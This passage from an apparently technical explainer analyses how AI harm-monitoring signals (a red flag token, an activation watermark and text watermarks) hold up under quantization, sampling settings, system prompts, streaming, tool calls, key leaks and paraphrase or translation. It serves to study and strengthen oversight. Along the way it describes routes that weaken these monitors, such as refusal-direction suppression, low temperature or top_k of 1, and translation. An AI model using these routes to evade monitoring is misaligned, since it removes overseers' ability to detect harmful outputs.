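Aremu and colleagues mention that a provider may quantize or fine-tune a base model before serving it, but the July 2026 version of their paper reports no test of the watermark on a quantized, pruned or further fine-tuned model.

There is some reason to expect the signal to survive quantization, because random rounding errors are nearly perpendicular to the secret direction. If such errors moved a hidden state by a tenth of its length, its similarity to the secret direction would typically change by only about 0.002. But real rounding errors may not be random. Coarse rounding could also erase some of the weight changes that embed the watermark, which are probably small because the training uses a low learning rate.

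The researchers could quantize the watermarked model and repeat the jailbreak tests to see whether the signal survives. This would take little time, because generating the prompts and evaluating the responses took them about half an hour on one graphics card.

Even if the watermark survives, the provider needs a new threshold after each change to the model. Suppose the scores of permitted responses are normally distributed with a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.03 then gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If quantization raises every score by 0.05, the same threshold flags 3.4% of permitted responses. A service with a million permitted responses a day would produce about 34,000 false flags instead of 10,000. If quantization lowers the scores, the monitor produces fewer false flags but misses more violations.

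To set the new threshold, the provider has to score permitted responses from the changed model. If it scores 10,000, about 100 will exceed a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, which is enough to estimate the true rate to within about 20% of its value. The same precision at a false-positive rate of 0.01% takes a million responses. A provider that hosts hundreds of customers' fine-tuned models would have to repeat this for each one.

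A new threshold can't help if the change has moved the scores of violating and permitted responses closer together. So the provider would also have to rerun the attack tests and might have to embed the watermark again.

The monitor must also have access to the hidden states, so it has to be part of the software that runs the model. The secret directions are easy to store, since twenty of them for the 7-billion-parameter model come to about 72,000 numbers.

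### Released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to read its flags or hidden states, and can also change the model. In an earlier version of their paper, Xhonneux and colleagues tested an attack that suppresses the part of the hidden states associated with refusing. The Llama model still produced the red flag token, but the attack succeeded on Mistral and Phi-3.5.

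A text watermark can still be useful after a model is released. Researchers have tried training models to imitate watermarked text, and adding random noise to the weights and then looking for traces of it in the model's writing. Others have trained a model together with a classifier that recognises its output, but this method has no statistical guarantee about false positives. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that watermarks for open models were not yet suitable for deployment, because they lower the quality of the text and even fine-tuning for other purposes can wear them away.

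The conditional watermark is an improvement for a developer who can collect many answers, but it doesn't yet solve the problem for someone who has found a single harmful text.

### System prompts and sampling settings

A company that builds a product on a model usually gives it a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the conversation. The French watermark survived all eight system prompts that Gloaguen and colleagues tried, again with 1,000 pooled answers. The eight included two leaked GPT-5 prompts, one that told the model to answer only questions about the weather, and one that told it to talk like a pirate.

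The studies of the red flag token and the activation watermark report no such tests. A system prompt could affect both, because it influences every hidden state that follows. For example, a company might tell a model to stay in character as the narrator of a crime story. The activation watermark misses many violations in fiction, and permitted crime stories might score higher than the ordinary answers the provider used to set the threshold.

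Many services also let developers change how the software draws each token. Three settings are common:

- Temperature divides every logit by a constant before softmax. A value below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier.
- Top_k restricts the draw to the *k* most likely tokens.
- Top_p restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

Anthropic says that changing any of the three settings from its default can make the text watermark unreliable in six older Claude models: Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. It doesn't explain the cause or say why the warning leaves out newer models.

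One likely cause is that some settings leave the watermark fewer choices. In the earlier SynthID-Text example, "overcast" has a 60% chance and "grey" has 40%, and the winning word has a score of 1 in 62% of cases, against 50% by chance. At a temperature of 0.2, the chance of "overcast" rises to 88%, and the winning word has a score of 1 in only 55% of cases. Detection would then need more than five times as much text for the same confidence. If top_k is 1, the software always picks the most likely token, so the text carries no watermark.

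A red-green watermark that a model learned in training is less vulnerable to a low temperature, because the preference for green tokens is already in the model's probabilities. If training raises a green word to 86% and leaves three others at 6%, 5% and 3%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the green word to 99%. Gloaguen and colleagues detected the French watermark at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1. They also detected it when the company running the model added its own red-green watermark, as it might to meet the EU marking duty.

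With the red flag token, the provider should read the probability before applying the customer's sampling settings. Suppose the flag has a probability of 0.001, which is enough to cross the threshold on Llama, and one other token has the rest. A temperature of 0.5 cuts the flag's probability to about one in a million, and a low top_k removes it. Xhonneux and colleagues tested repeated sampling at a temperature of 0.9 and a top_p of 0.9, and the defence worked almost perfectly. They don't report results for other settings.

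Sampling settings don't change the hidden states for a given text, so they affect the activation watermark only by changing what the model writes. A high temperature could still produce unusual wording that scores differently from the responses used for calibration.

### Cloud hosts, streaming and tool calls

Anthropic applies its watermark at the model level, so the text carries it whichever Claude product the user chooses. Anthropic's list shows every model except Opus 3 as carrying the watermark on partners' cloud services.

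A violation mark inside the model would require more cooperation from a cloud host. The host's software would have to compute the score, and the host and the model's developer would have to agree on who stores the flags and who reads the flagged conversations. With an activation watermark, the host would probably also need the secret direction, which would give attackers another place to steal it from. No study of violation marks tests this arrangement.

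Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model has written it. The red flag token suits streaming because it gives a reading at every position.

The activation watermark's score covers the whole response, but the provider doesn't need to know the final length to start computing it. The weights in the average are each token's position divided by the length of the response, and the length cancels out. After *n* tokens, the score is

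Tₙ = (1·c₁ + 2·c₂ + … + n·cₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

In the earlier example, the similarities −0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.5 give running scores of −0.20, −0.07, 0.12 and 0.27. The provider can update the score at every token with almost no extra work, so it has a score even if the user stops the answer halfway. But a running score based on a few tokens will vary more than a finished one, so it would need its own thresholds.

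An agent's output may consist largely of tool calls, which are short commands in a fixed format. A payment order, for example, might contain only the tool's name, an amount and an account number. The model has almost no choice of tokens in such a call, so a text watermark is hard to embed. The other two signals give a reading for every token of a tool call, but the researchers trained them on written answers to harmful requests. None of the three studies tests tool calls.

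Gloaguen and colleagues suggest using their opening and closing tags to mark either the reasoning or the answer of a reasoning model. A developer could at least keep a text watermark from interfering with commands by using the same method to limit it to prose.

### Replacing a key

A provider may need a new key because the old one has leaked or attackers have learned to evade the monitor. SynthID-Text uses its key only when sampling tokens, so the provider can change the key without retraining the model. The detector must keep the old key to recognise text already in circulation.

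The keys of the conditional text watermark and the activation watermark are built into the model's weights, so replacing either key means training and checking the model again. Checking can take longer than training. Aremu and colleagues needed four hours on one graphics card to embed the watermark and about 14 more to build the adaptive attacks for testing it. A much larger commercial model would need far more computing. To prepare for a leak, the provider could keep a second version of the model in reserve, trained with a different key.

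Replacing an activation watermark's key causes no problem for old responses, because the provider already scored them when the model wrote them. The red flag token has no key, but moving the signal to another reserved token would also require training.

The developer of a released model can't replace the key in copies that people have already downloaded. If the key leaks, anyone can test whether a text still carries the watermark, or add the watermark to text that the model never wrote. The developer can put a new key in the next version, but users may keep using the old version for years.

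### Rewriting, editing and translation

If the provider's monitor flagged the fraudulent bank email while the model was writing it, later changes don't affect the flag, but they do matter to investigators who have only the text.

Anthropic says that Claude's watermark survives copying and pasting, and may survive some editing. It may not be detectable in very short passages, in text mixed into other writing, or after heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation. Anthropic's help page gives no detection rates for any of these cases.

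In the red-green scheme, moderate editing can do a lot of damage because replacing one token can also remove the signal from the tokens after it. Suppose a 200-token text scores z = 4, and an editor replaces one token in five at random. If each green list depends on one preceding token, a position keeps its signal only if its own token and the one before it are unchanged, which happens 64% of the time. The score falls to about 2.6. If each list depends on three preceding tokens, four tokens in a row must be unchanged. Only 41% of positions keep their signal, and the score falls to 1.6, which is below the detection threshold even at a 1% false-positive rate.

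Mixing marked text with unmarked text weakens the signal, even if no marked word changes. If someone puts the same 200 tokens into an article with 800 unmarked ones, the score for the whole article is about 1.8. The detector could find the marked passage by testing each passage separately, but every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to paraphrase the French answers, and separately to translate them into Chinese and back. In a harder version, one model translated the answers into Chinese and a different model translated them back. They also made the same changes to the questions instead of the answers. The detector found the watermark in every case, but only when the answers were pooled.

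They did not test answers that stay in the second language. The translator would choose most of the words in those answers, so little of the pattern is likely to remain apart from names and numbers. If a scammer drafts a message with some other tool and has Claude translate it, the translation carries Claude's watermark, but the watermark will probably be lost if Claude writes the draft and another tool translates it.

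### Tests at each stage

In the table, "tested" means researchers measured detection on individual harmful responses under the changed conditions. "Partly tested" means they tried only one setting, or measured the signal only in pooled text from another domain. "Not needed" means the provider has already read the signal by that stage, or the stage doesn't alter it.

| Stage | Red flag token | Activation watermark | Conditional text watermark |
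|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Tested on one model, with the flag added back afterwards | Untested | Partly tested |
| Quantization | Untested | Untested | Partly tested |
| Pruning | Untested | Untested | Partly tested |
| System prompt | Untested | Untested | Partly tested |
| Sampling settings | Partly tested | Untested | Partly tested |
| Hosting by a cloud partner | Untested | Untested | Untested |
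| Streaming | Untested in a live service | Untested | Not needed |
| Tool calls | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Rewriting by another model | Not needed | Not needed | Partly tested |
| Human editing | Not needed | Not needed | Untested |
| Translation | Not needed | Not needed | Partly tested, only into Chinese and back |
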